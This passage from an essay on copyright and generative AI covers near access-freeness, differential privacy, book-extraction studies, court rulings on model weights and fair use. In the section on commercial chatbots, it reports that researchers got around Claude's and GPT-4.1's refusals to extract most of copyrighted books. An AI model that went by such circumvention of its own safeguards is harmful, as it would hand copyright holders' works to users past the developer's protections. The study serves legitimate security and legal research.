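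Tens of thousands of items can be enough to fine-tune an existing model, which is the use Cohen finds most promising. The theorem then covers the works in the fine-tuning data. It treats the existing model as a fixed part of the training procedure, so removing a work from the fine-tuning data does not remove it from the pretraining data. If the existing model tends to recite a famous novel, a user may copy it in the "clean room" too. Her β is then high, and the theorem no longer protects her. To avoid this, a developer would have to start from a model that had no access to those works, such as one trained only on licensed and public-domain text.

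Nobody can check whether a user is blameless. That depends on β, the probability that she would copy a given work if she used a model retrained without it, and β has to be tiny. To confirm a β of 3 × 10^−9 by testing, someone would have to watch her finish about a billion works with the retrained model without copying, then repeat the test for every other work. Cohen's proposal for deciding who should pay when copying occurs therefore depends on the training data instead of the user's conduct.

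Cohen admits to having no good argument that people can keep β low for works they already know, and writes, "I can't shake the belief that I could do it." Most people write without copying the books they have read, but Harrison's case shows that a person can copy without realising it. Keeping a song out of a model's training data does not remove it from a songwriter's memory. People also cannot tell from casual experience whether a risk is one in a million or one in a billion, and the theorem's usefulness depends on that difference.

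### Crediting some of the items

Livni, Moran and colleagues (2024), in *Credit Attribution and Stable Compression*, relax differential privacy by letting a procedure depend heavily on training items that it credits. The procedure outputs a model together with a list of credited items. Among the runs that leave an item off the list, the results must have nearly the same probabilities as if the item had never been in the data. The same ε and δ as in differential privacy limit how far the probabilities can differ. Ordinary differential privacy is the special case in which the list is always empty.

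A support vector machine, a simple classifier that draws a boundary between two groups of points, meets this condition exactly. The boundary depends only on a few points close to it, so the procedure can credit those points. Deleting any other point leaves the boundary unchanged. Livni and colleagues prove that any yes-or-no classification task learnable from a finite number of examples can also be learned this way, with ε and δ both zero. The number of credited examples grows only logarithmically with the size of the training set.

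The advantage largely disappears if the choice of which items to credit must also be differentially private. Either ordinary private training can learn the task without crediting any examples, or the number of credited examples must grow at least in proportion to 1 divided by the permitted error. With about that many credited examples, the procedure could learn from them alone.

Some licences, such as the Creative Commons licence common in academic publishing, allow copying and adaptation with attribution. Without such a licence, crediting a novelist does not excuse copying her novel, though the developer then knows whose permission to seek.

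## Extraction tests and the question whether the weights are a copy

Near access-freeness limits a model's outputs but lets its weights hold every work in the training data, while differential privacy limits the weights. How much this difference matters in court depends on how much of a work real models retain and whether a judge would treat the weights as a copy. Since 2025, researchers have extracted nearly complete books from a few models, and courts in Munich and London have reached opposite conclusions on whether the weights are a copy.

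### How much of a book a model retains

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 publicly downloadable models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta and some other developers used for training. The researchers drew half the books at random and chose the other half, which includes bestsellers and works by the writers suing Meta in *Kadrey*.

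They took 100 tokens from a book, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50 (the extraction probability). They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1 per cent, which requires an average of about 87 per cent per token. They repeated the calculation every ten characters through the whole book. The table shows the percentage of each book that lies in the second half of at least one passage with the stated extraction probability.

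| Model | Book | 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9 | 75.4 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5 | 15.0 | 4.4 |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

All three models were trained on Books3, so training on a book does not determine how much of it a model retains. Model size does not explain the differences either, because Llama 1 65B is almost as large as Llama 3.1 70B but retained far less of *Harry Potter*. At the 0.1 per cent threshold, both of these models retained less than 2 per cent of most of the 200 books, but more than 10 per cent of many others.

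An average doesn't show how much memorization varies between books. Llama 3.1 70B memorized only about 0.6 per cent of passages drawn at random from Books3, yet it retained nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. Companies defending copyright suits often cite such averages when they call memorization a rare bug. The variation also makes class actions harder for authors, because evidence about one book may not apply to another.

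Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the *Kadrey* plaintiffs, although the researchers could not extract some sections even with 800 tokens of context. Judge Chhabria relied on evidence that Llama produced no more than 50 words from any plaintiff's book. The two findings need not conflict, because the researchers tested passages of 50 tokens, or about 38 words. But a model that can produce most of a book 38 words at a time has retained far more than 50 words of it.

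To check that the method detects memorization rather than good guessing, Cooper and colleagues applied it to books that the models could not have seen. They tested about 62,000 passages from a novel published in 2025, after Llama's training data ended. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage had an extraction probability above one in 10^15. Another model, Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books, could continue only widely copied quotations in Coates's book, such as verses from the King James Bible.

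The researchers supplied 50 correct tokens for every 50 they tried to recover, so these percentages do not mean that a user could obtain the same share of a book without already owning it. If a book consisted of 2,000 such passages, each with an extraction probability of 50 per cent, a program that chose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities would recite the whole book with probability 2^−2000. Llama nevertheless produced nearly all of *Harry Potter* from its opening words, because the researchers used a program that searches for the most probable continuation instead of drawing at random.

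Lemley and Cooper write that extraction probabilities for such books are above 95 per cent "in all locations", but in the table less than half of *Harry Potter* reaches 50 per cent.

### Near-copies

Copyright law does not require an exact match. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, therefore estimated the total probability of all continuations that differ from the real text by at most a few tokens. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B gave the exact text a probability of 14.3 per cent and two slight variants 14.8 and 6.7 per cent, so the chance of a near-copy was at least 35.8 per cent. Always taking the most probable next token would have produced one of the variants, and a test that required an exact match would have recorded a failure.

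A 50-token passage has too many near-copies to check one by one. More than a trillion texts differ from it in at most two places if the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Random sampling would need about 100,000 draws per passage to measure a probability of 0.1 per cent reliably. The researchers instead kept the 20 most probable partial continuations at each token, then added up the exact probabilities of the finished ones that were close enough to the original. The total is a proven lower limit on the probability of producing a near-copy, because the search may miss some. In one example, the total was 89 per cent of the estimate from 10,000 samples and took about as much computation as 20 samples.

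Counting near-copies raised the share of Wikipedia passages that OLMo 2 32B could reproduce from 1.42 to 2.57 per cent. In some cases, Cooper and colleagues found passages that had no chance of an exact match but a more than 85 per cent chance of a near-copy. A consistent difference in spelling could have this effect. Lemley and Cooper report that Llama generated *Harry Potter* with American spelling, that the researchers' copy used British spelling, and that the two texts still matched by 99.2 per cent. Even the broader method does not count thorough paraphrases or borrowed characters.

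### Commercial chatbots and output filters

Commercial chatbots have safeguards that downloadable models lack. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 and measured the share of a book that appeared in the output in long, nearly exact stretches. For the first *Harry Potter* book, the highest shares were 95.8 per cent from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied with a direct request. The researchers had to get around refusals by Claude and GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter.

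Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract eleven books that were still in copyright. Most of their experiments recovered 10 per cent or less of a book, but they recovered nearly all of two books from Claude. These figures cannot be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each model and reported the results from those that worked best. The figures also do not measure how often ordinary users receive copied text, because the researchers set out to extract the books and mainly chose ones that Llama had memorized. The researchers told the companies about the problem in September 2025, and three months later their procedure still worked on some of the systems.

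Developers try to prevent such output mainly by training the model to refuse requests for protected text and by adding software that checks the user's request or the model's answer. An output filter might compare each answer with a list of protected works and withhold any answer that shares a long run of words with one of them. If the filter works, no user receives such a run from a listed work, however the developer trained the model.

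That is much less than a guarantee against substantial similarity, because it does not cover unlisted works, paraphrases or small changes. Suppose a filter blocks only the exact text in the *Gatsby* example, and the program draws another answer whenever one is blocked. Counting only the three texts above, the chance of a near-copy falls only from 35.8 to 25.1 per cent, because the two variants still get through. A filter with looser matching would catch the variants but also block more legitimate quotations and stock phrases.

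A filter also leaves the weights unchanged, and anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without it. Lemley and Cooper cite studies in which further training let researchers extract more of what a model had already memorized. Even so, filters can help a developer in court, as Anthropic's did in *Bartz*. Lemley and Cooper suggest that a court might even dismiss a copy in the weights as trivial if safeguards make it very hard for users to reach.

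### The Munich and London rulings

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled that ChatGPT infringed copyright by outputting the lyrics and that the model itself contained copies of them. That decision is under appeal, according to Lemley and Cooper.

In the same month, the High Court in London ruled on the picture agency Getty Images' suit against Stability AI, holding that the company's model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. In a passage that Lemley and Cooper quote, the judgment states that the weights "do not directly store the pixel values" of the training images and that a single image has only a limited effect on training. That may be true of most images, but a model can retain a few images much better than the rest, as Llama did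 with a few books.

The two outcomes may be compatible. The courts applied different laws to different kinds of work, on different evidence. Ahmed and colleagues mention the Munich case as an example of extraction with simple prompts. According to Haviv and colleagues, Getty got the model to reproduce its watermark by imitating the exact grammar and structure of Getty's captions. A court that considered how easily a work can be extracted could accept both results.

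U.S. courts have not decided whether a model is a copy of a work it has memorized, but they have rejected the broader claim that a model is automatically an adaptation of everything it trained on. When authors made that argument early in *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria called it "nonsensical."

### Whether memorized text is a copy

Under the U.S. Copyright Act, a copy is a material object that holds a work in a form stable enough for people to perceive, reproduce or communicate it, with or without a machine. A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann argue in *The Files Are in the Computer* (2025) that a model is a copy, in this sense, of any work it has memorized. By their definition, as quoted by Haviv and colleagues, a model has memorized a work if someone can reconstruct from the model an exact or nearly exact copy of a substantial portion of the work. They reason that if a model can output a long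 passage, the passage must be in its weights in some form, because it could not have come from anywhere else.

Haviv and colleagues accept that the weights contain information about the training data but deny that this makes them a copy. They argue that courts have cared about whether people can retrieve a work. An encrypted PDF contains as much information as the original file, but if nobody has the key, it is arguably not a copy. A person can open a PDF with ordinary software without knowing anything about its contents, whereas researchers who extract a book from a model often supply part of the text and know what they are looking for. Haviv and colleagues compare extraction to experiments that reconstruct pictures from brain scans. The scans contain information about a picture the person has seen, but that does not show that the brain contains a copy.

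Haviv and colleagues also say that memorization is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement. A model may memorize a phone number, which copyright does not protect. It may also generate a recognizable Super Mario that infringes, even if the scene matches no picture in its training data. They therefore want researchers to evaluate outputs and ask, among other things, whether similar outputs would arise without access to the original work. Near access-freeness is based on the same comparison.

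Lemley and Cooper reply that a prompt affects whether memorized text becomes visible, not whether it is in the weights. In the brain experiments, a separate program turns the scan into a picture, but a language model generates text without such a program. The *Harry Potter* result strongly supports their reply, because a few opening words cannot supply the rest of a 300-page book. The objection about prior knowledge is stronger against the percentages in the table, since the researchers supplied real text before every passage they tested.

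Haviv and colleagues also stress the user's role. In an earlier case about remote video recorders, a court held that the subscriber who pressed the button, not the company that ran the system, made the recording. That argument may help decide who is responsible for an output, but it does not settle whether the weights already contained a copy.

Lemley and Cooper expect courts to treat a memorized work as a copy only if people can extract it with relatively little effort. (Lemley has represented defendants in some of the AI cases, including *Kadrey* and *Bartz*.) On this view, Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of the first *Harry Potter* book but not of *Sandman Slim*. A work that emerges once in a thousand attempts probably would not count either. The model does not contain the other 999 answers ready-made, so it would be odd to say that it contains the infringing one ready-made. Lemley and Cooper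 compare this to Microsoft Word, which contains every letter needed for *Hamlet* but no copy of the play.

The effort needed to extract a passage depends on the program that chooses the tokens. Suppose a passage has a probability of 0.1 per cent and every other continuation is much less likely. Random sampling finds the passage about once in a thousand tries, but a search for the most probable continuation may return it every time. A model could therefore become a copy in law when researchers publish a better search method, even though its weights have not changed. Lemley and Cooper accept that whether a model counts as a copy will vary with the state of research. They would prefer a rule based only on outputs, but doubt that current U.S. law allows it.

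If the weights contain a copy, a developer may infringe by duplicating or distributing them, even if no user asks for the book. The risk is greater for companies that publish their weights than for those that keep them on their own servers. A court could also order the model destroyed, since removing one work from trained weights is very difficult. The developer could still argue that the copy is fair use.

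### Guarantees for outputs and for weights

This dispute affects which guarantee is useful to a developer. CP-Δ combines two trained models, and each may have memorized every work in its half of the data. If a court agrees with the Munich ruling, the two sets of weights could still be copies even though the combined model's outputs are limited. If a court follows the approach Lemley and Cooper expect, the limit could help a developer who keeps both models private, because users could reach only the combined model's outputs, but it would not help a developer who published the two models, because anyone could run either one alone.

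Differential privacy covers all these situations, because its limit still applies if someone removes a filter, trains the model further or examines the weights directly. A small enough ε also rules out the equivalent of an encrypted PDF, because the weights can then hold very little about one item in any form. None of these legal views requires a limit that strict. But the limit applies to the unit the developer chose, and a novel may fill more than a hundred such units.

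### The access and similarity games

*The Access–Similarity Lens* (Saha, Huang and colleagues) proposes a way to measure how much a model's weights reveal about a work. It describes two games between a copyright owner and a developer, one for access and one for similarity. An earlier version, *GenAI Copyright Evidence with Operational Meaning* (Chien, Saha and colleagues), included tests only on image generators.

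In the access game, the developer flips a coin to choose which of two data sets to train on. One set includes the owner's work or other items that share its protected expression, and the other leaves all of them out. The owner receives the trained model, the work and the data without those items, and must say which set the developer used. The true-positive rate of the owner's test is how often it detects access when there was access, and its false-positive rate is how often it reports access when there was none. Training meets the access standard (α, β) if no test with a false-positive rate of at most β has a true-positive rate above α.

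In the similarity game, the developer trains a model on data that includes the work. The owner's side receives the model and some partial information about the work, such as a caption, and tries to reconstruct it. Training meets the similarity standard (η, γ) if no method can produce a reconstruction within distance η of the work with probability above γ. Someone still has to choose the measure of distance and the threshold η, so the game does not settle what counts as substantial similarity.

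Saha and colleagues prove that differentially private training meets both standards with

*α = e^ε × β + δ*

*γ = e^ε × κ + δ*

Here κ is the best possible chance of guessing within distance η from the partial information, without the model. The access limit holds because differential privacy limits how much including the work in the training data can raise the total probability of the weights that would lead the owner's test to report access. The argument for similarity is the same, but uses the weights that would lead to a successful reconstruction. Both limits require the privacy guarantee to cover the removal of every item that shares protected expression with the work.

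Using κ partly answers the objection that researchers bring prior knowledge to an extraction test. If the owner's side already has the whole text, κ is 1 and a perfect reconstruction proves nothing about the model. A perfect reconstruction from only the opening words of a novel is strong evidence of memorization, because κ is then practically zero.

The access game is less like a lawsuit, because a developer who trained on a book had access to it whether or not anyone can tell from the weights. The owner may be able to prove access from the developer's records. Saha and colleagues point out that this can be difficult when the data are enormous and the relevant items are unknown, for example because the book appears only in altered form. Private training would make a test of the model less informative, but the developer would still have had access to the book.

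They also prove, using a variant of Cohen's biased coin, that a near access-free model can fail both standards.

### Measured protection and proved protection

Saha and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on mathematics abstracts and on short stories, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Pokémon pictures and on pictures from the web, with 1,000 training items in each case. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with CP-*k*, which discards outputs that look copied, and with private fine-tuning at several values of ε and a δ of 10^−5.

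The table shows the true-positive rates of their access tests at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Random guessing would give a true-positive rate of 0.01. The last column gives the limit from the theorem.

| Method | Abstracts | Stories | Pokémon | Web pictures | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.04 | none |
| CP-*k*, keeping 25% of outputs | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.11 | none |
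| Private, ε = 5 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 1.5 |
| Private, ε = 50 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.014 | 5 × 10^19 |

CP-*k* made little difference, and its higher scores on the pictures are within the experiment's margin of error. With private training, the tests were almost no better than guessing. If the probability of access was 50 per cent beforehand, a positive result for the abstracts would raise it to about 99 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 57 per cent with private training at ε = 5.

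To test reconstruction, the researchers generated ten outputs for each known prompt, selected the one that looked most like training data, and compared it with the original. Private training greatly reduced the success rate. CP-*k* reduced it only slightly for text and made no clear difference for pictures, even when it discarded three quarters of the outputs.

The access test is harsh on CP-*k*, because CP-*k* limits the probability of each output and does not guarantee that the training data stays hidden. The reconstruction test is fairer, because it uses only outputs that CP-*k* accepts. But as in the VA3 experiments, the researchers fixed the share of outputs to keep instead of a threshold in bits. The results therefore show that this filter had little effect, but they do not show that a model with a small *k* for every prompt would do equally badly.

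Private training modestly reduced the quality of the output. At ε = 5, the fluency rating given by another language model fell from 3.07 to 3.01 for abstracts and from 3.86 to 3.58 for stories. These ratings do not measure the loss of factual knowledge, which was the main drawback of private training in other experiments.

The measured protection was excellent, but the theorem does not guarantee it. With ε at 5 and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the proved limit on the true-positive rate is

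*e^5 × 0.01 + 0.00001 ≈ 1.48*

This limit is vacuous because no test can detect access more than 100 per cent of the time. Applying the definition of differential privacy in the other direction, to the chance that the test reports no access, gives a limit of 99.3 per cent, which still rules out almost nothing. To guarantee a true-positive rate of at most 10 per cent by the original formula, the developer would need an ε of about 2.3 or less.

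The same ε gives a much stronger guarantee against reconstruction when a guess is very unlikely to succeed. If κ is 2^−300, the limit on γ is about one in 100,000, and almost all of that comes from δ. If the similarity standard is so loose that an informed guess succeeds 1 per cent of the time, the limit is again 1.48. The researchers' tests used prompts that the owner's side already knew and measures that accept loose resemblance, so the guarantee would mean little without an estimate of κ for those measures.

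The gap between 1.3 per cent in the test on abstracts and 99.3 per cent in the sharper limit may exist because private training protects typical items far better than the worst case the theorem allows, or because a stronger test could detect access that these tests missed. The experiments do not establish which explanation is correct. They do show that ε is a poor guide to the measured results. Raising it from 5 to 50 multiplied the proved limit by more than 10^19 but increased the true-positive rate for abstracts only from 1.3 to 2.0 per cent.

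Some of the measured protection may also have come from shorter training. The private language models were trained for 10 passes through the data instead of 25, and the private image models for 25 instead of 50. Each update also used more items, so the private language models received only a fifth as many updates as the non-private ones, and the private image models an eighth. None of the study's 28 models appears to be a non-private model trained on the shorter schedule, so the effect of the noise and clipping on their own remains unclear.

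Saha and colleagues say an advantage of their standards is that an owner can audit them. If a developer claims that no test with a 1 per cent false-positive rate detects access more than 10 per cent of the time, an owner can disprove the claim with one test that does. But if the claimed limit is 148 per cent, no result could disprove it, because no test can detect access more than 100 per cent of the time.

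## Whether low dependence on a work amounts to transformation

A developer who could prove that its model depends little on any one book might claim that the risk of copying is low and also that the model has transformed the books. The second claim has some merit. For example, a picture generator may draw on an artist's entire output without drawing much on any single painting, and Vyas and colleagues do not regard this as a violation.

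At its strongest, the argument runs as follows:

1. Training on any one work makes no output much more likely.
2. The model therefore took little from each work that it would not have learned from the others.
3. What many works share is mostly unprotected, such as facts, ideas, style and the conventions of a genre.
4. The model's outputs therefore contain little protected expression from any one work.
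5. A model that takes only unprotected material resembles a reader who learns from books, so its use of the books is transformative.

### Testing the steps

Meta came close to asserting step 1 in *Kadrey*, in a filing that the U.S. Copyright Office quotes: "No individual text materially contributes to the performance of the model." But a model might perform just as well without a book that it can recite, and Llama 3.1 70B could nearly recite the first *Harry Potter* book. Step 1 requires a limit that covers every output, such as differential privacy or near access-freeness, and few models have one.

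Step 2 fails when several training items carry the same expression. Niva Elkin-Koren, Uri Hacohen, Roi Livni and Shay Moran give an example in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*. A model trained on Andy Warhol's pictures of Prince, but not on the Lynn Goldsmith photograph they were based on, could still output Goldsmith's protected expression and infringe her copyright, even if Warhol's pictures were fair use. The model's dependence on the photograph itself would be zero. Step 2 therefore holds only if "one work" includes everything derived from it.

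Step 3 is right about many cases. In 1930, a court let a film studio borrow from Anne Nichols' play *Abie's Irish Rose* the quarrel between a Jewish father and an Irish father, their children's marriage and the eventual reconciliation, because these were only ideas. For *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023) asked the image generator Midjourney for an "ice princess" and got portraits in blue and white with flowing hair and ice crystals. The portraits resemble Elsa from Disney's *Frozen*, but mostly in ways that are standard for the subject. Some of those features may have become standard because of *Frozen*, but they still count as ideas.

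However, expression can also be common because people keep copying it. A song's chorus does not lose protection when ten thousand websites quote it. Conversely, material found in only one work may be free to use. The writer Jay Robert Nash published a theory that the corpse identified as the gangster John Dillinger was someone else's, citing evidence such as physical differences between the two men. A court treated the theory and the evidence as facts for copyright purposes, so the broadcaster CBS could use them. A model that repeated Nash's theory might depend heavily on his books without infringing.

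The first three steps support only a weaker form of step 4. The guarantees limit how often a model produces a copy, but not how much protected expression each output contains. A model that copies only once in a million answers may still reproduce a whole poem in that answer.

Even if step 4 were true as written, step 5 would not follow. An output with no protected expression from a novel does not infringe the novelist's copyright, so the developer needs no fair use defence for it, and no finding of transformation. The developer does need a defence for copying the novel to train the model. Low dependence does not establish that this copying was transformative, because the training copy contained every sentence of the novel, however little the finished model retained.

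The U.S. Copyright Office also gives an example of two uses of the same audio model, trained on sound recordings, that differ in how transformative they are. The Office considers using the model to make new recordings for the same listeners "at best, modestly transformative", even if no new recording is substantially similar to an old one. It considers using the model to remove unwanted distortion from recordings more transformative. If the developer had trained the model with differential privacy, ε would be the same for both uses, because ε describes the training and not how the model is later used.

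The comparison with a human reader does not justify step 5. The Office rejects it because fair use does not excuse every copy made for learning. A student, for example, may not copy all the books in a library for her own education. The Office adds that people retain imperfect impressions of what they read, whereas a developer makes perfect copies and produces a model that can create at superhuman speed and scale. Low dependence would answer part of the point about imperfect impressions, since a model with a strict limit would retain little of any one book, but it would not answer the point about scale. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that Alsup and Chhabria also disagreed about the comparison.

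### Four cases

The table gives invented probabilities for four kinds of output. In the first three rows, the reference model was trained without the work in question or anything derived from it.

| Output | Reference model | Trained model | Difference | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parody of a particular song | 2^−250 | 2^−50 | 200 bits | Often fair use |
| Close copy of a poem | 2^−300 | 1/2 | 299 bits | Infringes unless a defence applies |
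| New story in a common genre | 2^−400 | 2^−399.9 | 0.1 bits | Lawful |
| Flood of new romances | Similar for each book | Similar for each book | 0.1 bits for any one earlier novel | Disputed |

The parody and the copy both depend heavily on one work. A model that had never encountered the song would almost never write a recognisable parody of it. But the parody comments on the song, while the copy replaces the poem. According to the summary printed with the Northern District of California's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the only market harm that counts under the fourth factor is substitution. A court cannot tell from the number of bits whether substitution occurred.

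The genre story suits the argument best. No single earlier story made it much more likely, and it takes only elements common to the genre. It is both low in dependence and lawful, but it is lawful because it contains no one's protected expression, so the question of whether it is transformative does not arise.

In the fourth case, each new romance is as independent of any one earlier novel as the genre story is, but it can still depend very heavily on all the earlier novels together. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 romances, and each one the developer adds makes the model 1 per cent more likely to write a saleable romance when asked for a story. Together they multiply the probability by about 21,000, which could take it from one in a million to one in 48, even though each novel alone makes almost no difference.

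Chhabria's dilution theory is about this collective effect. He was concerned that people could use models to produce competing works with a tiny "fraction of the time and creativity it would otherwise take", as quoted in Farella Braun + Martel's *Growing Momentum for AI’s Fair Use Defense*. The U.S. Copyright Office adds that musicians can lose income even if listeners still like their songs, because streaming services pay royalties from a shared pool. It cites the case of a man charged with fraudulently streaming thousands of AI-generated songs, who earned more than $10 million in royalties. The case shows how a pool can shrink, but because it involved fraud, it is poor evidence of how much lawful AI music would take.

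Public Knowledge's *The Fatal Failures of the Copyright Office’s Report on AI* calls dilution a "brand new, fringe theory" under which too much creative work counts as a harm, and Alsup rejected a similar argument. The model's dependence on each novel is 0.1 bits whichever judge courts follow, but the flood is lawful if they follow Alsup and may defeat a fair use defence if they follow Chhabria.

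Dependence therefore measures whether a particular work made an output more likely, which is close to the legal question of whether the defendant copied from that work. When the reference model would almost never produce something similar to the work, low dependence also shows that copies will be rare. Transformation depends mostly on the purpose of the use, but dependence does not measure that purpose, whether the material was protected, or what happened to the owner's sales.

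### Too strict and too lenient

Elkin-Koren and colleagues treat near access-freeness and differential privacy as two forms of algorithmic stability, the property that no one training item changes the result much. They argue that stability is both too strict and too lenient to serve as a test of infringement.

A limit on how much a model may depend on one work is too strict because the law often lets a new work draw heavily on an old one. The old work may be out of copyright. A developer could exempt such works by applying the limit only to protected ones, as Elkin-Koren and colleagues acknowledge. The unprotected parts of a protected work are harder to exempt, because a novel's ideas and its expression are in the same file. In one case they describe, the software company Borland copied the menu commands of the spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3. An appeals court allowed this because the menus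 were a method of operating the program. The law also permits some uses of protected expression itself, including parodies and trivial amounts of copying.

Near access-freeness can even reject a model that ignores its training data. For example, a program could answer every prompt with the same original poem, which takes nothing from anyone else's work. If the reference is a separate model that would produce that poem with probability 2^−500, the program is 500 bits away from it and exceeds any ordinary limit.

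One possible repair is to give the reference model for a song access to that song, but restrict the model to lawful uses of it, such as parody. Elkin-Koren and colleagues explain that this may not work because the trained model must also stay close to the reference models for all the other protected works. Suppose the reference model for an unrelated novel had no access to the song and would write the parody with probability 2^−250. With *k* at 20 bits, the trained model can write it with probability at most 2^−230, although the parody takes nothing from the novel. To permit the parody, every reference model would need access to the song and would have to give the parody a reasonable probability. Someone would then have to decide which uses of the song are lawful before building the reference models, although a court was supposed to decide that.

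Stability is too lenient when expression from one work appears in many training items, as with Warhol's pictures of Prince. Elkin-Koren and colleagues note that this is common in music. A songwriter usually proves that the defendant had access to her composition by showing access to a recording, and need not show that the defendant saw the sheet music.

Cohen replies in an appendix to *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*. He agrees that nobody can reduce copyright to a formula and calls the opposite claim a straw man. He wants a sufficient condition, one that makes copying unlikely whenever a developer meets it. The condition may be too strict, since failing it does not show that a model infringes, but it must not be so lenient that a developer could meet it and still have a model that copies. Cohen therefore treats repeated expression as the serious objection, which is why his theorem requires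 a golden dataset.

Cohen's reply answers the logical point well. A developer who promises users that copying will be rare doesn't need a condition that describes every lawful output. But Elkin-Koren and colleagues also worry about developers using these limits as filters, and a sufficient condition can still do harm there. A filter that blocks parodies and facts along with copies withholds material that copyright law leaves free. VaultGemma's weak results on trivia questions suggest this loss is real, though other effects of private training may explain part of the gap. Cohen's reply also doesn't support step 5, because a condition that makes copying rare doesn't establish the purpose of the copying that remains.

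### Copying from somewhere else

Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann object more directly to near access-freeness. They argue that copyright law does not excuse copying on the ground that the defendant would otherwise have copied from another source. Their example comes from Judge Learned Hand. If someone who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" composed the same poem, he would be its author and could own a copyright in it. Others could then not copy his poem, though they could still copy Keats's. Lee and colleagues call this second poet Shmeats. A person who copied Shmeats's ode could not escape liability by saying she would have copied Keats's instead.

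A developer may use the comparison with a reference model as a defence, arguing that a model trained without a particular novel would have produced a passage from it anyway. Perhaps it would have, but the actual model did train on the novel. If the novel and a licensed anthology both contained the passage, removing either one from the training data might not change the output, even though the model might have learned the passage from both.

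Cohen accepts the objection, so the only remaining value of near access-freeness is that it makes outputs resembling a protected work less likely. An owner will sue over the one output in a million that looks like her work, and the other 999,999 are no defense to that claim.

The comparison might still help as evidence of why two works are alike. Lee and colleagues list innocent reasons for similarity. Both works may draw on an earlier work, or both may accurately show Grand Central Station at midday. If a reference model produces similar pictures just as often, such an explanation becomes more plausible.

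The limit must be very small to be useful in this way. The trained model is at most 2^*k* times as likely as the reference model to produce something similar to the novel, so training on the novel could have added at most a fraction 1 − 2^−*k* of the similar outputs.

| *k* | Largest share added by training on the novel |
|---|---|
| 0.1 bits | 7% |
| 1 bit | 50% |
| 6 bits | 98% |
| 10 bits | 99.9% |

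At 6 bits, the limit for choosing among 64 drafts, nearly every similar output could be due to the novel, so the guarantee does not help the developer argue that copying was unlikely. Even a limit of 0.1 bits would not be conclusive, because the calculation counts only the copies that training on the novel added. It leaves out any passage that the model took from the novel but would otherwise have taken from somewhere else, as Lee and colleagues describe.

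Records are better evidence against copying than a formal limit on what a model takes from one item. When a songwriter sued the Bee Gees over "How Deep Is Your Love", the group presented a work tape of its members composing the song. A developer who can show that neither a work nor anything derived from it was in the training data has comparable evidence. But Lee and colleagues point out that this is hard to prove for a huge dataset. The owner can refute the developer's claim by finding a single item copied from her work.

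### Uses for a guarantee in fair use cases

As of early December 2026, no court or agency appears to have ruled on whether near access-freeness or differential privacy protects against copyright claims. Vyas and colleagues said in 2023 that it was an open question how far courts, lawmakers or regulators would accept near access-freeness. Courts and the U.S. Copyright Office have, however, considered less formal limits on what a model outputs.

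The Office's report of May 2025 links such limits to two of the fair use factors. It says that training may be more transformative under the first factor where effective restrictions make a system less able to serve the purpose of the original works. Its examples are models that reject requests for excerpts or refuse to write expressive works at all. It also says that copying whole works weighs less heavily against a developer under the third factor where safeguards keep protected material from users. The safeguards it lists are filters on prompts and outputs, instructions to the model, and training techniques that make infringing outputs less likely. A proved limit could count as one of these training techniques.

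Chhabria's treatment of the third factor shows how a developer might use a guarantee. He decided that factor for Meta even though the company had copied entire books, partly because its models would not output any meaningful amount of them. His evidence came from tests on particular prompts. A guarantee with a meaningful *k* would be stronger evidence because it would also cover prompts that nobody had tried, but a vacuous one would add nothing to the tests. The Third Circuit's decision in *Ross* limits the value of even a good guarantee, because Ross lost the third factor even though no user ever received a headnote.

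The first factor offers less support. A dependence limit makes a model less able to recite an existing romance without reducing its ability to write a new one. If the original was meant to entertain romance readers, a model that meets the limit can still serve that purpose, whereas a model that refuses to write fiction cannot.

A developer who argues that its model depends little on any one work also takes a risk, because the owner of a work can then ask why the developer needed to copy it. The Copyright Office reports the National Music Publishers' Association's argument that a search engine for books has to copy each book it covers, whereas a generative model hardly changes if one work is missing. The Office agrees that a large general-purpose model does not need any specific work, but accepts that it may need a very large number of entire works. The Association of American Publishers objects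 to excusing the copying on that ground, and says fair use should not give a "volume discount".

Chhabria thought that training on a whole book did more for the model than training on part of it, which helped Meta justify copying entire books. But he also found that Meta's use depended on the books' creative expression, because the statistical patterns the models learned were a product of that expression. This favored the authors under the second factor. A developer could hardly claim in the same case that it needed the quality of the authors' writing and that their writing made no difference.

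### Safe harbours and indemnities

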